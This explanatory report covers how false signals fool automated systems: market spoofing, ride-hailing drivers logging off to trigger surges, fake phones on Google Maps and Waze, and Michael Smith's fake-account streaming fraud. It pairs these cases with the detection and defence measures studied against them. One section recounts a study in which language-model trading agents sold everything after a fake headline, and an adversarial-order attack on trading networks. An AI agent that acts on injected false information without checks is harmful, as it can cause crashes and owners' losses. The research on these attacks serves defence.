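At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard on the CME stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group runs the exchange, so it had an interest in this account, but the timing supports it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices steadied after the pause and then rose, first for the E-mini and then for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index.

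The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising. The market had therefore been short of willing buyers before the pause, which may have let them return. One crash can't prove this, since prices might have turned at about the same time without the pause.

Like a loss cap, the pause worked without anyone having to know what was wrong. But it applied only to the futures, and a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts in individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). At first the halts covered only S&P 500 companies. An official advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news (FOW's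 *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

Trading pauses do almost nothing to prevent spoofing itself, because Sarao usually profited from a price move of about one tick, and an exchange that paused after every such move would hardly ever be open.

### Which programs spoofing fools

Wang and colleagues built a simulated market to measure what spoofing costs everyone else. Some of its traders ignored the order book and set prices from their own estimate of what the asset was worth. Others also learned from the book. They used recent orders to estimate f(p), the chance that an order at price p would succeed. A learning buyer who valued the asset at v then offered the price that maximised

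(v − p) × f(p)

In an invented example, v is $105. An offer of $100 has a 60% chance of success and an offer of $102 has an 80% chance, so the expected gains are $3.00 and $2.40, and the buyer offers $100. A spoofer then adds many false buy orders. The buyer sees many unfilled bids and lowers the estimated chances to 30% and 70%. The expected gains become $1.50 and $2.10, so the buyer offers $102.

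In the simulations, spoofing fooled only the traders who learned from the order book. The spoofer kept an order to buy 200 units just below the highest price buyers were offering, in markets where about 12 or 30 units normally waited on each side, and prices rose. With 28 traders in the market, the learners together lost 184 on average, while the others gained 19 by selling to them at inflated prices. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net loss was less than 1% of all the gains that trading could have produced.

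The spoofer earned much less than the others lost. In separate runs, a trader who bought one unit and later sold it made on average only about 4 more by spoofing in between. The simulations probably understate what a spoofer can gain, because that trader dealt in a single unit. The gap was smaller in a real case, in which a trading firm made $10.5 million by spoofing over two years and cost other traders $32.6 million, according to Zwirb, in *CFTC and DOJ Sanction Proprietary Trading Firm for Spoofing*. A fine that only took away the firm's profit would cover about a third of those losses.

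Traders can defend against spoofing by ignoring the order book, and some simulated traders did so when the researchers let them change strategy. Most of the markets still had traders who learned from the book, because it remained useful even with a spoofer present. These markets also usually produced larger total gains than markets in which nobody could learn from the book. Spoofing is therefore likely to persist, since the traders it exploits have good reason to keep using the book.

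The profit from spoofing depends on the size of both the false orders and the market. Byrd found that smaller false orders provoked less reaction from the programs in his simulated market and so earned the spoofer less. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Liquidity* that spoofing is much less profitable, and does other traders less harm, in markets where many orders are waiting. Yet Sarao made his fortune in one of the most heavily traded products in the world by displaying orders worth more than $100 million, which few people with a home computer could do.

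### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange could make false orders less effective by showing less of the order book. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman tested a rule that hides the orders at the K best prices on each side and shows only those behind them. A spoofer who wants anyone to see his orders must then place them further from the current price, where they have less effect. He also can't see how many real orders would be filled before his.

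Hiding one or two prices made spoofing less common in most of the simulated markets and eliminated it in some. When the asset's value moved little or moderately, honest traders did better than with a fully visible order book. When it moved a lot, they did worse even with only one price hidden, because the hidden orders were often out of date by the time they appeared. Hiding four prices led many of the traders that learned from the order book to stop using it.

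A spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices by sending small test orders. In the simulations, this usually took several attempts each time, and some test orders resulted in unwanted trades, so the cost and risk generally exceeded the gain.

The result depends on how the victims read the order book. The simulated learners responded most to false orders right behind the best price. Sarao's layered orders were usually three or more ticks away, where hiding two prices would not have concealed them. Hiding prices could even make false orders more misleading to a program that only adds up the orders it sees. In the invented order book above, the spoofer's 800 offers raise the sellers' share of all visible contracts from 50% to 72%. With the two best prices hidden on each side, the same offers raise it to 79%, because fewer real orders remain in view.

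Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange. Wang and colleagues let the learners ignore orders at one chosen price level. Learners that ignored the level right behind the best price, where false orders were most effective, recovered much of their loss, and they lost little by doing this when nobody was spoofing. The spoofer could move to another level, but earned less there.

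### Trading agents that read the news

People are beginning to let language models trade for them. Customers of the US broker Robinhood can connect AI agents that buy and sell shares, and two other brokers have followed, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). These agents decide partly by reading news and social media posts, so a false statement may mislead them as a false order would. The person who posts it needs no money to back it and can reach every agent that reads the same feed.

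Mengxiao Wang (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested this danger by showing three language models a fake headline and several real hoaxes, including a false press release that sank Emulex's shares in 2000. The models sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 agents that acted on these decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. A real market also contains people and programs that would ignore the headline or buy at the lower price, so the simulation shows what could happen if agents like those tested dominated trading.

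There is less evidence on false orders. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) showed that misleading orders can fool neural networks that predict prices from the order book. The attack used a mathematical model of how each false order would change the data the network received, so it took far more expertise than Sarao's method. *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) trained a language model on simulated orders, trades and cancellations. The model learned to produce valid sequences of events almost perfectly but failed to keep track of which orders were in the book. The experiment did not test whether a trading model with this weakness would be easy to mislead with false orders or would react too erratically for a spoofer to profit.

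The designs that Wang examined lack the kind of safeguard that helped in 2010. None of the 15 academic papers describes a way to halt trading without first consulting the language model. Seven of the projects had released their code, and none of the seven has a limit on losses or on the size of a holding that is enforced outside the model. An ordinary program could, for example, refuse to sell more than a tenth of a holding in an hour without the owner's approval. The owner would then keep at least nine-tenths of the shares for that hour after a fake headline, though the delay could cost the owner money if the headline were true.

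## False location and availability signals in ride-hailing, delivery and navigation apps

In 2019, drivers waiting in a car park at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their Uber and Lyft apps at the same time, so that the companies' software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare. By hiding supply, they did the reverse of a spoofer, who misleads trading programs by displaying supply that he does not mean to sell.

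Ride-hailing, delivery and navigation apps use data from phones to estimate things such as how many drivers are free or how fast traffic is moving. These estimates can be wrong if someone switches a phone off, leaves it somewhere or carries a hundred phones at once.

| Case | What the app inferred | What was happening | Real use or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan National Airport, 2019 | few drivers were free | drivers were waiting with their apps off | real use, passengers faced higher fares |
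| Amazon Flex near Chicago, 2020 | a driver was right beside the shop | a phone was hanging in a tree | real use, other drivers lost work |
| Google Maps in Berlin, 2020 | traffic was crawling | an artist was pulling a cart of 99 phones | art performance, may have diverted some drivers |
| Waze tests | traffic was crawling, or there had been an accident | software was imitating phones on empty roads | research, no known harm |

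### Logging off at Reagan National

Surge pricing raises fares when passengers outnumber free drivers. The operator hopes the higher fares will bring more drivers to the area and persuade some passengers to wait.

WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, the local television report that exposed the practice, describes a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night, they turned their apps off for a minute or two, then turned them back on when the fare was high enough. One driver told the station that the group knew when planes would land and logged off five minutes beforehand. He said the resulting surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*).

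The trick cost the drivers almost nothing. Lyft told Youn and Theodorou that most of its drivers earned $20 an hour on average. At that rate, two minutes offline would cost a driver about 67 cents, and a driver parked without a passenger would lose even less.

The drivers said that Uber took 35 to 40% of each fare and paid them too little to cover their expenses. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the practice and described it as working together within the companies' terms. Lyft disagreed, saying that the practice broke its guidelines and that it could remove drivers from the platform for it. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that it had technical safeguards. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reports that drivers elsewhere in the US contradicted Uber's claim that the practice was not widespread.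 Lior Zalmanson, who studies ride-hailing at the University of Haifa, had already found drivers in 2016 and 2017 arranging online to avoid certain areas until prices rose.

### When logging off pays

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, model the decision as a game between two drivers. They compete for D customers on average, where D is between 1 and 2. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the fare is

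fare = base + max × (D − S) / D

where max is the highest possible surge. Otherwise passengers pay only the base fare. A driver who has logged off can come back and take a trip at the higher fare before the software reacts, but a driver who stayed online gets the first customer.

The table shows each driver's expected earnings under these rules in an invented case with a base fare of $20 and a maximum surge of $10.

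| Average customers (D) | Both stay online | One logs off (online driver / offline driver) | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $21.67 / $4.33 | $18.00 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $23.75 / $14.25 | $24.00 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $24.44 / $19.56 | $27.00 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain by logging off together, but each does better by staying online whatever the other does, so neither logs off. With 1.6 customers, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. With 1.8 customers, each does better by logging off, whatever the other does.

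Unlike the drivers in the model, the men in the car park could talk to one another, and many of them presumably met again the next night. That makes it easier to sustain an arrangement that a stranger would be tempted to break.

Uber responded to the reports by limiting the surge at the airport. Schröder and colleagues argue that such a cap is ineffective and may even backfire where high fares drive many customers away. Suppose two customers are waiting on average, the base fare is $20, and each extra dollar puts off 1.5% of customers. If the surge can reach $40, a driver earns more by staying online than by logging off, whether the other driver is online ($20 against $16) or offline ($40 against $24). If the operator scales the surge down so that it peaks at $10, logging off pays better in both cases ($21.25 against $20, and $25.50 against $25), because the smaller surge drives away fewer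 customers.

The airport's prices suggest that the cap did not solve the problem. In data from June 2019, after Uber had introduced the cap, the fare still jumped repeatedly in the evenings, but now to the same level each time.

Another possible fix is to make fares react more slowly when drivers log off. If the software counted a parked driver as available for ten minutes after he logged off, a two-minute absence would not change the fare. But fares would also rise more slowly in a real shortage, so it would take longer to attract more drivers.

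### What price records reveal about collusion

To see whether the same thing happened elsewhere, Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. They subtracted the base fare from each estimate to get the surge. They then separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from sudden ones, and measured the size and frequency of the sudden ones.

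Six other places had a pattern like the airport's, with many short surges, especially in the evening. Two were in New York and the others in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. The incentive to log off exists wherever prices react to supply, so drivers outside Washington have probably found it too.

But the researchers could not see how many drivers were online anywhere, and they acknowledge that their results do not prove that drivers caused all of these surges. A train that delivers 300 passengers at once or a few long trips that take most of the nearby drivers away might also cause a short surge. The comparison also depends on a single confirmed case, so nobody knows how often the same pattern appears in places where drivers are not manipulating surges.

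At Reagan National, the researchers estimated demand from the number of seats on arriving planes. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., they found no apparent correlation between arrivals and the surge. Crowds of passengers therefore probably didn't cause the price jumps, but the result also fits poorly with the driver's claim that the group timed its log-offs to the landings. Perhaps planes landed so often in the evening that the timing made little difference.

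Even a record of every driver's app would not show whether the drivers had colluded, because with 1.8 customers in the example above, each driver gains by logging off without any agreement. A hundred drivers who watch the same price and have learned the same trick could log off at the same time without communicating. The drivers at Reagan National did agree to do it, but the evidence for that is their own account on camera.

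Zalmanson told Youn and Theodorou that only Uber could detect these patterns with near certainty. The company could see, for example, whether a hundred phones in one car park went offline in the same minute and came back two minutes later.

### Why a surge multiplier rewards refusing short trips

Drivers can also exploit a surge without causing one, by turning down the less profitable trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) explains why the usual form of surge pricing encouraged this and analyses Uber's fix. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university, and the paper provided the theory behind the company's new system.

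Ride-hailing companies traditionally multiplied the fare during a surge, for example by 1.6. Uber replaced the multiplier with a fixed amount added to each trip, such as $7.80, with some adjustment for very long trips. Under either system, the driver keeps the surge rate for the whole trip even if the surge ends partway through.

Suppose a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute and a surge will end in 10 minutes. She gets a request for a 10-minute trip. If she refuses it, she will get a 40-minute trip five minutes later, while the surge is still on. If she accepts it, the surge will end as she finishes, and she will spend the next 35 minutes on trips at the normal rate. The table compares her earnings over the 45 minutes. The fixed addition is $12.50 per trip because adding that to both fares costs the company as much as doubling them.

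| | Accepts the short trip | Refuses it and takes the long one |
|---|---|---|
| Surge doubles the fare | $10.00 + $17.50 = $27.50 | $40.00 |
| Surge adds $12.50 | $17.50 + $17.50 = $35.00 | $32.50 |

Under the multiplier, she gains $12.50 by refusing, because the long trip extends the surge rate for another half hour. With the fixed addition, she loses $2.50. By the same logic, drivers have reason to avoid long trips just before a surge, since they will miss it if they are far away when it begins.

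Garg and Nazerzadeh call a payment rule incentive compatible if a driver who knows the length of every trip, and wants to earn as much as possible over time, still accepts them all. For a trip of length τ that starts during a surge, they prove that such a rule can take the form

pay = mτ + z × q(τ)

where m and z are constants and q(τ) is the chance that the surge is off when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and an hour usually passes between them, q is about 45% for a 10-minute trip, 77% for a 40-minute trip and never more than 80%. The second part of the payment therefore hardly changes once trips reach a certain length, which is why a fixed addition is a good approximation.

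It is imperfect because it pays too much for short trips and too little for long ones. If the surge in the example above lasted all evening, a driver could earn $17.50 every ten minutes from short trips, and so would turn down the 40-minute trip at $32.50. Garg and Nazerzadeh find that a multiplier may work better when a surge is likely to last all day. They also show that if surge periods pay far more than normal ones, no payment rule for the normal periods will get a driver to accept every trip.

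To test the idea on real trips, the researchers used records of 503,383 journeys by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit company in Texas that multiplied its fares during surges. For each trip, they found another driver who had been free nearby and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. As the multiplier rose, long trips became more valuable to drivers but short ones did not. When the researchers recalculated earnings from the same trips with a fixed amount added to the fare instead, short trips during high surges became worth about $15 an hour more. This calculation assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way under the new payments.

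The fixed addition doesn't stop drivers from logging off together. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges in dollars, which suggests that Uber had already introduced the fixed addition there. It may even have made the trick more attractive, since each driver could count on the full $10 or $12 however short the trip was.

### How Uber's surge changed afterwards

Not all drivers welcomed the fixed addition. Asia Rhodes, a driver in Charlotte, North Carolina, complained to WSOC-TV that Uber still multiplied the passenger's fare but now paid her a flat amount, so the company could make about $50 more than she did. In comparing the two systems, Garg and Nazerzadeh assume that drivers as a group receive the same total under both. The pricing formula does not require a company to keep that total the same, so Rhodes's complaint and the theory could both be correct.

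In January 2020 Uber changed its Californian fares in response to a state law designed to turn gig workers into employees (Fortune, 2020). The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, explained that Uber was dropping the flat surge there and returning to a multiplier. According to Garg and Nazerzadeh, Uber was also showing Californian drivers each trip's destination and estimated pay before they accepted it. Drivers could therefore recognise short trips, which the multiplier had again made worth refusing.

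Uber later reversed the change and went back to the previous year's system, which showed the surge as a dollar amount on the map. It told drivers in a notice that the aim was to encourage more ride requests. The company did not attribute either switch to gaming. Comparing how often Californian drivers refused short trips before and after each switch would test the theory much better than a recalculation can.

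Uber has also added a premium to individual trips that it expected drivers to refuse. A spokesperson told The Rideshare Guy that the company would base the premium on signals such as distance, fare and how many drivers were currently rejecting requests. Drivers might be able to game this premium in much the same way as the surge, because it should go up if they all refuse trips for a while.

### Phones in trees

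Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (September 2020) described a scheme among contract drivers for Amazon Flex, an app through which people deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. Somebody hung several phones in a tree close to an Amazon delivery station or Whole Foods shop in the Chicago suburbs. Participating drivers synced their own phones with those in the tree and waited nearby.

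The drivers were competing for Instant Offers, jobs that a driver has only a few minutes to accept. The Independent explained that a phone beside the building received the offer significantly earlier than one further away, and passed it on to the synced phones. Routes lasted two to four hours and paid $18 an hour, according to Fortune (2020), so each paid $36 to $72 in total.

Amazon had a sensible reason to favour nearby drivers, who can collect an order sooner. But when many drivers are waiting and are ranked by distance, a few metres can decide who gets $72, although they make no difference to the customer. The scheme mostly moved work from some drivers to others, and the deliveries presumably still arrived.

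Before the story came out, Amazon had tried to discourage drivers from gathering in Whole Foods car parks, where they were taking up customers' spaces. Within days of the story, drivers were saying that the trick no longer worked. Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack* reported that drivers who had used it were getting fewer offers, while those further away were getting more. Amazon would not discuss the scheme, but it told Bloomberg that waiting in the car park or using the shop's Wi-Fi was not an effective way to get offers (*Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, 2020).

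The evidence that Amazon changed its software comes from the drivers, but the shift they described is what one would expect if the software had started giving less weight to how close a driver was. A company could do this by choosing at random among all drivers within, say, ten minutes of the shop. A phone in a tree would then have no advantage over one at a driver's home within that range, and the customer would wait at most ten minutes longer.

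### A handcart full of phones

Google Maps estimates traffic from the movement of phones. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a small red cart around Berlin at walking pace with 99 phones inside, all running the app. The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) reported that the map showed traffic jams on the streets he walked along, including one of the main bridges over the Spree.

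The performance required patience to borrow and rent 99 phones, but no technical skill. Weckert confirmed that the performance was real in an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Digital Trends wrote that Google Maps sent drivers in the area down other streets to avoid the false jam. If so, some people took a slightly longer route for no reason, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

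### Fake cars on Waze

Faking a traffic jam may not require any phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who simulated spoofing, used software that imitates a phone to test Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. They ran the tests on remote roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped two because real Waze users came near.

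On an empty road, one fake car was enough. Waze showed congestion whenever it drove below 40 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, and the false jam lasted for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else came past. On a busier road, fake cars have to outvote real ones. From their tests, the researchers inferred that Waze calculated the speed of traffic roughly as

speed = (v × n + a × k) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of cars in the larger group (slow or fast), v is that group's speed, k is the number in the smaller group, and a is the average speed of all the cars. The formula gives extra weight to the majority. Suppose ten real drivers pass at 65 mph. Nine fake cars at 10 mph would bring the estimate down to about 53 mph, which is too fast to count as congestion. Eleven would bring it down to about 22 mph, and Waze would show a jam. This weighting limits the effect of a few drivers who have stopped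 for reasons other than traffic, but it also lets anyone who can fake a majority of the cars control the estimate.

Users can also report accidents, police and road closures by hand, so residents tired of through traffic have a reason to invent an accident on their street. Wang and colleagues found that a single device could place such a report anywhere, and that it stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there". On a busy street, passing drivers would soon remove it. But drivers who believe the report and take another route can't contradict it, and an accomplice can keep it on the map by thanking the person who posted it. Google Maps also displayed these false reports without checking them, about two minutes after Waze did, but it did not display the false jams.

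A laptop could run only ten simulated phones at once, so the researchers worked out how the Waze app communicates with its server and wrote short scripts to do the same. A single server could then run 1,000 fake cars with little effort, and the researchers made a stretch of Texas highway appear jammed on the map for an hour. This is a fake-account attack, in which one person uses many accounts or devices that the system counts as separate people. Writing the scripts takes more skill than most of the cases here require, but using someone else's scripts would not.

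Attackers could also use fake cars to track real people, because Waze showed users where others nearby were. The researchers tested this by following one of their own devices through Los Angeles, and captured 16 of the 18 positions it reported. They told Google, and an update in April 2016 made Waze report a user's position only while the user was driving and hide the start and end of each trip. The researchers estimated that this cut the data available for tracking to about a tenth. Waze described the change as a way to save battery power. People could still create fake cars after the update.

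### Checking which phones have met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that checks whether phones are physically near each other, because a script simulating a phone can't physically pass a real one. When two phones seem to be close together, the server sends one a random name to broadcast as a Wi-Fi network, and the other has to report the name it picks up. In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

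Each success adds a link between two devices, and over months the links form a network. The server starts with a few devices it already trusts, such as the public Wi-Fi in a café, and trust spreads from them along the links. More of it flows between phones that have met often. Fake cars can have any number of links to one another, but their only links to everyone else run through the real phones their owner carries, so little trust reaches them. The server can then flag the devices with the lowest trust scores.

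The researchers tested this only in a simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When the attacker had one real phone, a randomly chosen fake scored below a randomly chosen real user more than 98% of the time, even if that phone had recorded 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance.

An accurate detector can still wrongly flag many real users. In one analysis, the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of devices, which would be 1,100 out of 11,000. Even if those included every fake, at least 100 would be real users, or 1% of the 10,000 real users. Waze had an estimated 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013, and 1% of those would be 500,000 people. Waze could set a stricter threshold, but drivers in remote areas and people who have just installed the app would probably still score badly, because they have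 met few other users.

The researchers also considered simpler but weaker defences. An attacker can get around text-message verification with disposable numbers and make fake cars look like phones by routing them through a mobile connection. If Waze ignored all reports that contradict one another, an attacker could disable the map for a whole area by sending contradictory ones.

Proof of physical presence works against scripts, but Weckert's 99 phones were actually on the bridge and could have exchanged network names with every passing car. A phone in a tree outside Whole Foods could have done the same. In these cases, an operator has to determine whether each phone represents a separate vehicle or an available driver. Google could, for instance, count phones that stay within a metre or two of one another for several streets as one vehicle. Weckert's phones would then have counted as one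 slow vehicle, and a bus full of passengers would not be mistaken for a queue of cars.

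## Fake listeners on music streaming services

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties for songs that almost nobody heard. From 2017 to 2024 he ran thousands of accounts on services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and used software to play his songs continuously from those accounts. It was a fake-account attack, like the one researchers tried on Waze.

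### What a play is worth

Each streaming service sets aside a percentage of its revenue for royalties rather than paying a fixed price per play, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). One pool of this money goes to performers and record companies in proportion to their share of all plays, usually through distributors, which deliver music to the services. Another goes to songwriters and publishers, partly through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a US non-profit. A play often earns less than one cent.

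Fake plays add little to the royalty pool, so most of what a fraudster collects comes out of other people's royalties. Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and play 500 songs, and it pays out $7 of every $10 in royalties. The pool is $7,000, or 1.4 cents per play. A fraudster opens ten accounts for $100 and has each of them play 19,000 songs a month. The pool grows by only $70, but he has 190,000 of the 690,000 plays. He receives $1,947, and everyone else's royalties fall from $7,000 to $5,123.

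Plays also influence recommenders, the programs that use people's listening histories to choose songs for each listener. A simple recommender might offer people who play song A the other song that is most popular among them. If 20 of them also play song B, 30 fake accounts that play both A and C will put C ahead of B. Fake ratings can move a product up a shop's ranking in much the same way.

Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, notes that people use fake plays both to make songs look popular and to collect royalties. Doing both with the same song is hard, because a song has to stand out to be recommended, and Smith took care that none of his songs stood out.

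### Smith's accounts

Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people, some of them abroad, to register accounts under invented names. He had as many as 10,000 accounts at a time. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per user, and paid with debit cards he got by claiming that the invented people worked for his company. Between about 2020 and 2023 he loaded $1.3 million of his royalties onto those cards.

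The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. Smith bought macros, short scripts that repeat a set of actions, and adapted them to keep the music playing. He also used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, so the accounts would not all appear to be in his home. This took a lot of organisation and lying but little technical skill, and he did not break into any of the services.

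On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what the accounts could earn:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 52 cloud accounts × 20 | 1,040 |
| Plays per day | 1,040 × 636 | 661,440 |
| Royalties per day | 661,440 × $0.005 | $3,307.20 |
| Royalties per month | $3,307.20 × 30 | $99,216 |
| Royalties per year | $3,307.20 × 365 | $1,207,128 |

An account that makes 636 plays a day without stopping spends about 2 minutes 16 seconds on each song. No person listens like that, so the accounts should have been easier to spot than the songs. Smith could have made them look more human by playing 66 songs a day on each of 10,000 accounts, for nearly the same total. But each account would then have earned only about $9.90 a month, roughly the price of an ordinary subscription, instead of $95. Even a generous limit on daily plays would therefore have removed much of his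 profit, though family plans would have left him some.

### Hundreds of thousands of songs

Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he complained to an associate in May 2019. He had started with a music publicist's catalogue and then tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company. Under a contract signed the following February, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for 15% of the streaming revenue or $2,000, whichever was greater. The company's head described the songs to Smith as "instant music". The files had random strings of letters and numbers for names, and Smith generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as "Calm Knuckles". By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000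 a month, close to what he had estimated in 2017.

Even spread over 100,000 songs, a billion plays would average 10,000 per song, so prosecutors were wrong to write that tens of thousands of songs would get only a couple of plays each. Spreading the plays out still works, because 10,000 plays over five years and four services is only 500 a year on each service, which is not unusual for a song.

According to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026), the accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, about four times the rate in Smith's 2017 email. In February 2024, Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That is about 0.3 cents per play, less than the half-cent he had assumed.

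### Who noticed, and who stopped paying

Companies began to suspect Smith within about a year. In March 2018 a distributor warned him that one of his songs showed signs of fake plays. In October the distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to withdraw his releases. Smith replied, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!" In March 2019 a streaming service also concluded that there was abuse and told another of his distributors. Smith complained to the service that it had removed his music and withheld his money without showing him any proof.

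None of this ended the scheme. Smith used several distributors and streaming services, and if one dropped him, the others could keep paying him. The accounts also looked unrelated, so closing some left the rest running.

The MLC halted Smith's royalties in March and April 2023, five years after the first warning. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that the MLC had questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly. Spreading the plays across many songs kept each one inconspicuous but required an enormous catalogue. Even 100,000 songs in five years would be about 55 a day. Smith's representatives insisted that he had written them all himself.

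The MLC withheld mechanical royalties, the part of songwriters' income that it handles, and says that it identified the fraud early and prevented their diversion. The scheme began in 2017, however, so the detection was not very early. The MLC had no control over the royalties for recordings, and prosecutors say the scheme continued into 2024. They charged Smith in September 2024, a month after The MLC (2024) announced that an outside company, Beatdapp, would add to its fraud detection.

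### Eighteen months in prison

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, so the details in the indictment were never tested at trial. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years, and the maximum was five. Smith also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million.

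His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disagreed. The lawyers had a point about individual losses. Spotify alone listed more than 6 million artists in 2021, and $8 million over seven years, shared equally among them, would be about 19 cents each per year. But every other fraudster could make the same argument, and the combined loss could be large.

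Forfeiture only takes back what a fraudster gained, so deterrence depends mostly on prison and the chance of getting caught. That chance has been low. Cooke calls this the first US conviction for streaming fraud, and the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people saw little legal risk in such fraud. A Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months in 2024 for inflating plays on 689 tracks, and an appeal court raised the sentence to 24 months the next year.

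### AI tracks on Deezer

Anyone can now obtain the large catalogue that Smith needed a business partner to supply. Fully AI-generated tracks made up about 10% of uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By September 2025, the share was 28%, or just over 30,000 tracks a day (Deezer, 2025). In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

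AI-generated tracks account for only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Across all music on the service, 8% of plays that year were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

These figures imply that most fake plays on Deezer went to music that Deezer had not classed as fully AI-generated. If AI tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, then fake plays of AI tracks were about 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a third of the 8% that were fake. If AI tracks had only 1% of all plays, they accounted for about a tenth of the fake ones.

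AI music generators leave traces in the audio that people usually can't hear, and Deezer's detector searches for them. The traces differ between generators, so the detector can often identify which one made a track. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer sells the detector to others, so it has an interest in reporting low error rates.

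Since 2025, Deezer has left tracks it detects as AI-generated out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. By August 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks this way. It also labels these tracks for listeners, album by album to reduce errors, and in October it promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides them from search results. It excludes plays it identifies as fake from royalties, whoever made the music. In July 2026, it said it would also delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

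Deezer credits its ban on recommending AI tracks for their low share of plays. That is plausible, but the company has not published a comparison with a service that does recommend them. AI music may reach more real people on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. But one track was enough to be counted, and some of these people may have added it on purpose.

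The ban protects listeners from fake popularity, but it does little to stop someone like Smith, who collected royalties without help from recommenders. The detector checks only how a song was made, not whether real people play it. And a fraudster can keep tracks from being deleted for inactivity by having a bot play each one twice a year.

### Minimum plays, charges and payout formulas

Services have also changed the rules on who gets paid. Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million* mentions that Spotify announced stricter payout rules in 2023. Under those rules, which took effect in 2024, a recording earned nothing until it had 1,000 plays in 12 months.

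A minimum play count makes it harder to spread fake plays thinly across many songs. If Smith's 4 billion plays were split evenly among 200,000 songs on four services over five years, each song had 1,000 plays a year on each service, exactly Spotify's minimum. He could have cleared it by using half as many songs, but each song would then have had twice as many plays and been easier to notice. The rule is therefore useful mainly alongside a good detector of suspicious songs.

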